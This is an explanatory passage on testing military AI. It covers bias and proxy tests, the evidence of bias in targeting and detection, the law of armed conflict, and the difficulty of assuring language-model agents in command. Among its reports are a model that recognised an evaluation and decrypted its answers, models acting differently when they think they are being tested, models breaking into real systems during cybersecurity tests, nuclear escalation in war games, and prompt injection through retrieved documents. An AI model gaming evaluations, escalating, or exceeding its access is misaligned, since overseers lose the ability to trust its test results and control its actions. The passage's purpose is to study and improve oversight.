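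For the drone, testers could take 500 pictures of buses and replace the lettering with text in another script. Perhaps 30 labels change from civilian to military and six change the other way. If the new lettering were equally likely to push a label in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests, so the lettering affects the label. Because each picture serves as its own comparison, the test needs fewer pictures than a comparison of two separate groups, and it requires only the model's outputs.

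The method works best when an attribute can change independently of the others. Testers can change a region code in a table of radar tracks and nothing else, but the result may be a combination that never occurs, such as a desert province with heavy snow.

A changed label is sometimes correct. For example, adding a red cross to a lorry ought to affect how the system treats it. Groups can also fare unequally even when the label stays the same, because the model may rely on something else that differs between them.

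### Proxies

A proxy is a feature that carries information about an attribute the model does not receive. The drone's network may have no region code, but it can infer the region from road surfaces, roof shapes or soil colour. In Kleinberg and colleagues' formal model, the scoring rule is not given a person's group but can still be biased between groups. In the extreme case, the other features reveal the group completely.

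Deleting the sensitive attribute is therefore a weak safeguard. It can also make testing harder, because without a record of each vehicle's region nobody can calculate error rates by region.

Testers can look for proxies by training a small separate program to predict the group from the model's inputs. As with a probe, success shows only that the information is available to the network. How testers can find out whether the network uses it depends on the kind of model and their access to it:

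| Task | Readable model | Black box, outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Measure error rates by group | Run it on cases with known groups and correct answers | The same |
| Find the effect of one attribute | Read it from the rule | Run many edited inputs |
| Check a suspected proxy | See whether the rule includes it, then remove it and re-test | Edit the feature and see whether labels change |
| Find a proxy nobody suspected | Compare every feature in the rule with the groups | No direct method; an unexplained gap is a reason to keep looking |

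The first row shows why a black box can still be audited this way. NIST treats every program it tests as a black box and still measures group differences in detail. An examiner with access to the weights can also use probes to check whether the network represents a suspected proxy.

A readable rule makes proxies easier to find but does not settle whether using them is acceptable. Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so anyone can see that race is absent. But if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, both the number of recorded offences and the later arrests that the model predicts partly reflect that practice. A judge can see that the rule uses prior offences and object to it, whereas with a black box someone would first have to suspect that they mattered.

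For the drone, the dirt road may be both a proxy for region and useful evidence, if armoured vehicles do avoid tarmac. Removing its influence could reduce false alarms in poor provinces but also cause the network to miss more tanks. Testers can estimate both effects by retraining the network on pictures in which road surface no longer predicts vehicle type, then measuring the two error rates in each province. The authority still has to decide how many missed tanks it would accept to avoid mistaking one bus for a tank.

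## Evidence of bias in military AI

To measure bias, testers need to know which group each case belongs to and what the correct answer was. Armed forces often know neither, which is one reason there are few published measurements for military systems. The clearest are the accuracy figures for Project Maven by terrain and weather, which came from journalists. Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, wrote that evidence of bias was easy to find in civilian AI but that there was less research on military applications. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, still called the humanitarian consequences relatively underexplored. Most of the evidence consists of arguments about how bias could arise, or measurements of civilian systems that do similar work.

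### Which groups matter in war

Civil discrimination law usually covers race, sex, religion, age and disability. Some of these categories matter in war too, but a drone's camera may not record any of them. A family may be at risk because they drive the same model of pickup as the local militia, or live where houses resemble those fighters used in the last campaign. Testers who compared error rates only by ethnicity and sex would miss both problems.

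Chandler describes how the choice of training pictures creates such differences. More than half the pictures in ImageNet came from the United States and Britain, and less than 3 per cent from China and India. A program trained on it labelled a white woman in a wedding dress as a bride, but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as "performance art". Blanchard and Bruun give a military example in which a system meant to recognise protected buildings learns what churches look like in the West and applies that everywhere.

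Behaviour can be even harder to classify. The table gives examples of signs that a military system might use as proxies. Most of the examples come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| What the system detects | What it might infer | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Use of prepaid phone cards | Membership of an armed group | Migrant workers often use them |
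| A group of men with rifles | Fighters | A hunting party or a celebration |
| People gathering around a building | A temporary command centre | A religious event |
| Shouting, or no reaction to an order | Hostile intent | A sensory or intellectual disability |
| Little phone activity | No civilians nearby | Residents too poor to own phones |

Bias can disadvantage men. Chandler warns that a program might over-identify men as combatants, which would endanger male civilians and cause it to miss female soldiers. An enemy who noticed this could disguise its fighters as women.

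### When nobody knows who was a combatant

Everyone at a test range knows which vehicles are tanks, but whether a man with a rifle in a village was a fighter may depend on what he was doing that week, and observers may never find out. Chandler argues that a system trained on records from the war in Afghanistan would probably learn to treat men of military age as potential targets, because those records reflect decisions that soldiers made partly on the basis of age and sex.

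Testing a model against official records can be circular. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. A model trained and tested on such records could label every military-age man a combatant and score highly.

One of the few accuracy figures for a system that rates people comes from *"Lavender"* (2024), in which the journalist Yuval Abraham reported Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a program that scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. According to his sources, the program marked as many as 37,000 people, and staff who checked a sample of several hundred found it right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, some 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. The sources said the errors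 included police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

The 90 per cent figure measures agreement with intelligence officers, who could have made the same mistakes as the program. It is also not broken down by group, so nobody can tell whether police officers, for example, faced a much higher error rate than other civilians.

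An army can at least calculate how much its ignorance matters. Suppose it labels n people as fighters, later confirms that c of them were civilians, and never establishes the status of u others. The share of wrong labels is then

at least c/n and at most (c + u)/n.

| | Province A | Province B |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled as fighters | 200 | 200 |
| Status later established | 80 | 80 |
| Of those, civilians | 20 | 5 |
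| Possible share of wrong labels | 10–70% | 2.5–62.5% |

Province A looks worse, but the ranges overlap too much to tell from the records whether it is. If the unknown cases resembled the known ones, the rates would be 25 per cent in Province A and about 6 per cent in the other province. That assumption is doubtful, because investigators may learn more about the dead in places that journalists and aid workers can reach.

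### Bias and the law of armed conflict

The fullest legal analysis is SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025). It defines bias as an unintended inclination for or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. Such bias can cause harm if a system misidentifies civilians as targets or fails to detect them. SIPRI drew on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons. Its findings are therefore expert judgements about what could happen, and the report does not estimate how often it would.

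One of the workshop's cases was a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it searches for a target, which would hold fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that gestures of surrender vary between cultures. Surrender is also rare in most datasets, so developers would have few examples to train or test on. Most participants agreed that using the weapon against people would be unlawful if it could not recognise local ways of surrendering.

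In another case, the system attacked buildings. An arms depot is a military objective by nature, but a house that officers use as a command post is one only while they use it. To recognise the command post, the system has to interpret how people move around the house, so it is more likely to mistake worshippers for soldiers.

Detection failures mainly affect estimates of civilian harm. SIPRI gives the example of a program trained without pictures of people in wheelchairs, which then leaves them out of its count. Data collected before a war also go out of date, because the proportion of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict.

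Three rules of the law of armed conflict are relevant:

- Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Misidentification can lead to a breach.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program that overlooks some civilians makes the expected harm look smaller.
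- Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and to take constant care to spare civilians.

SIPRI emphasises precaution most, because a commander can breach it through negligence. A biased program does not automatically make an attack unlawful, and legality depends largely on whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the bias. A test that exposes a high error rate for buses in one province would therefore make it harder for the army to claim later that it did not know. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) concludes that measures against bias may be a legal duty as well as good practice.

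Two points of law are unsettled. Some experts told SIPRI that general markers such as age and sex are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each target individually, while others said the law leaves armies broad discretion over how they describe targets. The law also forbids "adverse distinction", discrimination by race, sex, religion or similar criteria. The rule clearly protects prisoners of war, but states have not agreed whether it applies to choosing targets. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, adds that newer phrases such as "bias mitigation" may not match the established standards of human rights law (HCSS, 2025).

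SIPRI's first remedy is training data that represent the place where the army will use the system. Collecting such data may be impossible, and it can mean more surveillance of the people the army wants to protect. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that developers usually work far from the battlefield and that even a difference in soil can degrade a system's perception. It also describes a bias that no dataset would fix, in which a user misreads the output. For example, an analyst might read a score that measures uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that the person is a terrorist.

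Most of the experts SIPRI consulted preferred to restrict autonomous weapons by keeping them out of populated areas and using them only against objects that are military by nature. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has gone further in one respect by calling on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its blog has published Bruun and Bo's argument and a similar one in Bode and Bhila's *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024), but both pieces give their writers' own views. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* treats legal reviews of new weapons as a key check. SIPRI suggests that such reviews include tests of whether outputs differ across demographic groups.

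### Children and person detectors

Some civilian research has measured the second kind of harm, the failure to detect people. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Martim Brandao added labels for age and sex to a standard collection of street photographs and ran 24 leading detection methods on them. All 24 missed children more often than adults. Differences between men and women were not significant.

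In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 street pictures with 20,115 age labels. On average, the detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

Suppose a similar program counts people in a courtyard before a strike, and it misses 20 per cent of adults and 40 per cent of children. If ten of each were present, it would count eight adults and six children, or 14 people instead of 20. A commander who relied on that count would underestimate the number of people at risk by 30 per cent, and the number of children by 40 per cent.

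The figures do not transfer directly to a drone, which views people from above and from much farther away. Part of the gap may come from size, since a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. An army could check this by comparing results for children and adults who appear the same size in the image. If the gap disappeared, using a sharper camera or flying lower might help more than training on extra pictures of children.

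The evidence of bias against disabled people is mostly anecdotal. Jutta Treviranus, who directs an inclusive-design research centre in Toronto, tested traffic-control models with footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models' decision was to drive through her. After training on more pictures of wheelchair users, they made the same decision with greater confidence, apparently because they had learned that wheelchairs move forwards.

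### Bias bounties and medical chatbots

The Pentagon has also used a public contest to look for bias. In January 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office opened a month-long "bias bounty" with $24,000 in prizes. Participants tried to make an open-source chatbot produce realistic examples of bias against legally protected groups.

In a later exercise on military medicine, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. In January 2025, the office reported more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

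The 800 findings are most useful as a list of things to measure, especially as they came from people who knew what a dangerous summary looks like. Like the results of a falsification search, they do not give an error rate. The total also includes faults other than bias, and several clinicians might have reported the same fault in different words.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the records of 617 people in care in England, made a second version of each with the person's sex changed, and had language models summarise both, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasised health needs more when the record described a man, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A military hospital could run the same test on its own notes and repeat it with each new model.

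### Crisis advice that depends on the country

Language models can also treat countries differently. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, alliances and international cooperation. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models varied their advice by country, and often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

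Changing the country named in a scenario is a counterfactual test, but the name also carries information about alliances, weapons and geography, so some of the difference in advice might be reasonable. Testers could separate the effect of the name from the effect of these facts by writing the relevant facts into the scenario and giving the countries invented names. If two invented countries with identical forces and allies received the same advice, and the advice differed again when testers used the real names, the names themselves would be affecting the advice.

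Testers must also repeat each question, because models can vary their advice even when the question stays the same. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found inconsistent answers from all five models they studied, including when they removed the countries' names. For example, a model might recommend a blockade in 12 of 20 runs for one country and 8 of 20 for another. If the country made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

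A separate worry is that models escalate too readily whichever country they advise. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues raised it in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had each of five models play all eight countries in a simulated world. All five sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

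The problem persisted in more capable models. *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026), reports on 21 simulated nuclear crises that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another. On each turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose to surrender. Newer models have since replaced all three.

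These results show how models behave in games, where nobody dies and the rules may reward boldness. It is also hard to say how much escalation is too much, because nuclear crises have no established correct answers, but human players provide one possible reference. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and differed significantly on particular actions. Experts can be wrong too, but knowing where a model differs from them can help a commander decide which recommendations to question first.

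### Screening staff for loyalty

Some disputed systems raise a more basic problem than unequal error rates. Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?* that, as of July, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate how trustworthy its staff were from their text, voices and faces. She relied on declassified slides and earlier official statements. Critics argued that the approach lacked scientific backing, would compound errors and might violate civil liberties.

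The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, replied that current research for its polygraph programme did not include generative AI, large language models or the coding of facial movements as emotions. As Sternstein describes it, the agency said that some of the AI in the slides is not part of the current revamp, which does not rule out using it later.

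A classifier can learn to recognise buses because buses exist and people can agree on which pictures contain them, but disloyalty may have no consistent sign in a voice or a face. Inferring disloyalty from a tremor requires assuming that the tremor indicates stress, that the stress indicates deception, and that the deception indicates a threat to security. An honest employee may be stressed because the interview could end their career.

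Facial expressions are weak evidence of what a person feels, let alone of loyalty. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowled only about 30 per cent of the time when they were angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

Correct labels are scarce too. Some of the people labelled loyal may be spies whom investigators missed. If the labels come from confessions during polygraph interviews, a program may learn to recognise people who confess under pressure.

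Spies are also rare, so most alarms would be false. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test that catches eight of the ten. Even with accuracy near the top of the range found in studies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy.

Bias measurements could make a program that screens employees for disloyalty look better than it is. A program that flagged 5 per cent of employees at random would have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 95 per cent in every group. It would pass a comparison of error rates between groups even though its flags were unrelated to disloyalty. An authority should therefore ask for evidence that the program detects disloyalty before comparing groups.

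### "Objectivity" as a procurement criterion

US policy now has two official meanings of bias. The Department of Defense first undertook to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities", in rules that Blanchard and Bruun quote. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 AI strategy made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI. This criterion addresses suspected political bias, which developers may have introduced deliberately.

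According to the strategy, ideological "tuning" by developers, which it associates with diversity programmes, can stop a model from giving truthful answers. The strategy directed the department's AI office to establish benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. An executive order of July 2025 had already required language models across the federal government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them.

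Some evidence suggests that large language models have a political slant. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood and colleagues showed 10,007 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants perceived most of the models as leaning left on many questions, and Republicans and Democrats often agreed. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But perceived slant is an imperfect guide to objectivity, because a true answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it.

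Critics object that nobody can define neutrality without taking a position. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, argues that developers can only approximate it and should say which approximation they have chosen. Defence procurement adds the risk that officials will choose test questions whose "objective" answers match the government's policy. A commander using a model that passed might then be less likely to learn from it that the policy was failing.

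The two meanings of bias can also conflict. Suppose a supplier finds that its medical chatbot understates women's symptoms and retrains it. Under the older rule this is a correction, but an official looking for ideological tuning might count it against the supplier. Comparing both versions' answers with the patients' later outcomes would show which was more accurate. Political questions are also irrelevant to many systems, such as the drone's image classifier, which would pass an ideological test even if it mislabelled many buses.

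One way to test a language model for bias is to ask it to argue for a position and then for the opposite one, and compare the quality of the answers. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts. It used one of its own models as the main grader, so a government buyer would want an independent grader and people to check a sample of the grades.

A military buyer would learn more from testing a model's forecasts, because they can eventually be checked against events. Testers could ask the model for the probability of success for each of 100 operations planned by their own side and 100 planned by an opponent. If half of each group succeeded, but the model had given their side's operations an average probability of 70 per cent and the opponent's 50 per cent, it would have overestimated their side's chances by 20 percentage points. The testers could then tell the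 model that it was advising the opponent, repeat the questions with new operations, and see whether it overestimated the opponent's chances instead.

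## Language-model agents in military command

An agent is a language model that uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. Suppose a headquarters asks an agent to track enemy air-defence launchers and suggest what to do about each. The agent might search the drone archive, find a vehicle that the image classifier labelled military, query a second agent about which aircraft have the fuel to reach it, and write three options for the commander. If the vehicle was a bus, the options are based on the classifier's mistake, however well written they are.

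Testers can judge a classifier one label at a time, but they need to judge an agent on its whole sequence of steps, because a good final answer can hide a bad step, such as opening a file without authority. The agent also chooses which databases and tools to use, so testers cannot set all its inputs in advance. Because it keeps notes between shifts, it may act differently on Friday than it did on Monday. When it delegates a task to another agent, its output becomes that agent's input.

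### Language models and agents in current use

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a set of agents called Agent Network. According to its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department writes that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It promises rigorous testing but does not describe any tests. A defence intelligence security official from outside the programme told Defense One that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

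Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to help generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal list of Claude's tasks that also includes intelligence assessments and simulated battles. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the campaign involved 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and that Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day.

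None of these accounts separates Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven's. Palantir, which makes Maven, lists generative AI and computer vision as separate capabilities, according to CSIS. Claude may have found new targets or only ranked and summarised targets that image recognition and analysts had found. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model. The accounts also do not establish whether Claude worked as an agent or answered one question at a time, and they give no error rate.

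Maven has since changed models. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a senior official who said in September that Maven's work had moved to other suppliers "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Lessons about Claude's reliability in Epic Fury may not apply to the models that replaced it.

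Cyber units have more ambitious plans for agents. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire network-protection team made of agents. Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) describes documents about plans for autonomous agents that would hack adversaries. Elsewhere, adoption is uneven. One official told Vincent that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work.

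### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods can support a decision to field language-model agents in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. These covered eight subjects, including robustness, security and teamwork with people, at three stages from component tests to monitoring in service. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, grouped them into four clusters, and argue that all eight hold less well for agents.

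| Cluster | What the tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Specifiability | Testers know what kinds of input will arrive | The agent chooses its sources, and a retrieved document may contain an enemy's instructions |
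| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally's agent joins after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference leads to a different plan |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | New memories alter behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| Stability | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities, perhaps because it misread the commander's intent |
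| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did apart | Separate agents write sound supply and strike plans that assume different timetables |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to step in | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

Richard and colleagues argue that the assurance case breaks down in its argument, the link from evidence to claim. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force and passes it from one watch to the next. The claim might be that the picture is accurate, with a month of successful trials as evidence. Both can be sound. But at sea the agent stores its own inferences alongside real observations, without labelling them, and relies on them later. The trials then no longer show how the agent on duty behaves, but no rule requires a new test because nobody has changed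 the software.

In an experiment cited on composability, an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. Each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that testing two models separately does not establish that they are safe together.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred most of these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents themselves. They also read only public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

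### How errors build up over many steps

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, so some tasks are too complex for it to do reliably. An agent can avoid part of that limit by taking more steps or calling other programs, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a task has 20 steps, and each succeeds independently 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

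0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one task in five would therefore contain an error. To get the whole task right 99 per cent of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

The steps are probably not independent, because each depends on what came before. The chance of a faultless run is the chance that the first step succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Those chances may fall as the agent's notes get longer and its early choices limit later ones. They may also vary between tasks, and the agent may notice and repair some errors before they do harm. In each hypothetical case below, a test of single steps could report 99 per cent success.

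| What happens over 20 steps | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every step succeeds independently 99% of the time | 82% |
| Success falls steadily from 99% at the first step to 95% at the last | 54% |
| The agent repairs nine in ten of its errors | 98% |
| One task in 20 is hard, and each of its steps fails 20% of the time; the other tasks have no errors | 95% |

Testers therefore need to run whole tasks. If they ran 300 different tasks without a failure, the 3/n bound would support the claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100, without any assumption about the steps inside each task. The tasks would still have to meet the bound's usual conditions.

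### When a model recognises a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which a tank classifier cannot do. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of web research, had twice raised the possibility that it was being evaluated, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review by independent experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

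Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability earlier, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The models in that study are now old.

Recognition matters if it changes behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks its restrictions in 0.1 per cent of tasks when it thinks it is in a test and in 5 per cent otherwise, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. The testers will measure a rate of

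0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%,

but the rate in use will be 5 per cent. More trials would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. A model may also recognise a test and behave no differently, so testers have to check. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the internal signals linked to recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, and a military agent that did so in a crisis could be as dangerous as one that behaved well only in exercises. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence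 that their surroundings were real. Richard and colleagues cite the July disclosure as a sign that even developers have not worked out how to evaluate their most advanced models.

One partial remedy is a shadow trial, in which the agent receives live data but nobody acts on its output. For an agent that only reads and advises, the trial can look almost the same as real use. A shadow trial works less well for an agent that issues orders, because the agent may detect that its orders have no effect.

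### What makes agents easier to test

In some ways, testers can examine an agent more thoroughly than they can examine a human staff. If an agent needs ten minutes for a task, 100 copies can finish 3,000 runs in five hours, whereas testers could not put a planning officer through the same situation 3,000 times. The runs should cover many situations, because repeating one measures only how much the agent varies in that situation.

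Testers can also record every reply the agent receives from its tools and play the replies back. If they then remove one stored memory and the plan changes over repeated runs, they have evidence that the memory affected it. A classifier's weights contain no comparable list of readable facts that testers could remove one by one.

Grading thousands of runs is harder. Testers can use another language model as a judge, but Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to sorting cases for review than to certification. They cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

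Agents also leave readable logs. The written reasoning in a log may omit what influenced a decision, but records kept by the tools can show which files the agent opened and what commands it sent. The volume of text makes these logs hard to review. Twenty billion tokens are about 15 billion words, which would take 125,000 people an eight-hour shift to read. Much of that text is probably repeated input, but programs would still have to do most of the reading.

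Restricting an agent's permissions gives the firmest protection. As with a run-time monitor, a simple program can stand between the agent and its tools and block any action the rules forbid. An agent that can read databases but has no access to the system that transmits strike orders cannot order a strike, whatever it writes. Permissions do not protect a commander from bad advice, because an agent can propose a target and fail to mention the school next door without exceeding its permissions.

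### Narrower claims that evidence could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how an agent system will behave. They think an assurance case could still support narrower claims if the methods mature, and set out ten:

| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from a written operating envelope | An enemy can change the conditions |
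| Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps behind a good answer | Checks of each step, tool and order of actions | Open-ended plans often have no agreed right answer |
| Rules check the most consequential actions before they happen | Permission checks, formally verified where possible | A commander's intent is often too vague to write as a rule |
| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs, then monitoring in service | A stable average can hide unstable cases |
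| Testers can find the cause of a change | Logs, replays and edited memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| A correction reaches everything that relied on a false memory | Tests of deletion and rollback | Other agents may act before it arrives |
| A team of agents is as reliable as tests of its members suggest | Tests of the whole team in different arrangements | Results may lapse when membership changes |
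| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Deliberately altered messages; structured handovers | The methods are new |
| Testers can trace how an error spreads | Planted errors | Checks may miss false content in the correct format |
| Testers can detect behaviour that appears only in the team | Monitoring of how agents coordinate | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. Some evidence can only come from using an agent in service, so whoever approves the agent would have to keep reviewing that approval.

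None of the ten claims covers supervisability, the last of the four clusters. Richard and colleagues left it out because it requires experiments with human operators, which their collection of practices did not include. It also depends on solving the stability problem, since judging whether an officer trusts an agent the right amount requires knowing how reliable the agent is. They leave the decision about what level of risk is acceptable to the authority that fields the system.

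Agent Network's main safeguard, the department's promise that commanders will remain in charge of every decision, depends on the missing cluster. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and published accounts do not include the number of officers who shared the work of checking them in Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

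Approval rates cannot show whether officers are still checking an agent's options, because the rates rise both when the agent improves and when officers stop checking. As with the drone's labels, an army could distinguish the two by planting options it knows to be wrong. If officers approve 98 per cent of all options, including 15 of 20 planted ones, their approval is weak evidence that an option is right.

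## The rules for certifying military AI, and who applies them

An officer who trusts the options an agent proposes also relies on the people who approved the agent. Rules specify who those people are and what evidence they must see. For weapons, the main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version.

### Which systems the US directive covers

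The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator selects the individual targets, or a specific group such as one formation of tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The same kind of image classifier could therefore face very different rules:

| Use of the classifier | Status under the directive | Senior review |
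|---|---|---|
| An unarmed drone sends labels to an analyst | Not covered | None |
| An armed drone attacks only vehicles that an operator selects | Semi-autonomous | None |
| A gun at a base shoots down incoming drones while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | None |
| An armed drone searches a province and attacks vehicles it labels military | Autonomous | Before formal development and again before fielding |

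The exemption for local defence exists because missiles can arrive faster than people can react. The Patriot battery at Dhahran, which was deployed to stop missiles aimed at the area, would probably qualify for it today.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It would not cover the Army's planned hacking agents, and it probably would not cover Agent Network. Such systems must still pass other checks, including the tests in Manual 5000.101. The directive sorts systems by who makes the final selection, regardless of how much that person depends on the software. But a wrong label can lead to the deaths of a bus's passengers whether the drone fires by itself or an analyst passes the label to a bomber crew.

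Where senior review applies, three officials must approve the weapon at each of two reviews. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section.

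### Which demands testers can check

Most of the directive's demands have a part that testers could measure and a part that somebody has to judge.

| Demand | A possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon completes its attack within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Verify the monitor's code, then fly to the limits | Whether an enemy will feed it a false position |
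| It works against adversaries who adapt | Let an opposing team change its tactics during the trial | What a real enemy will invent |
| Developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | Plant a fault and time the correction | Whether the correction causes a new fault |
| Commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Plant wrong targets and count how many get through | Which level is appropriate |
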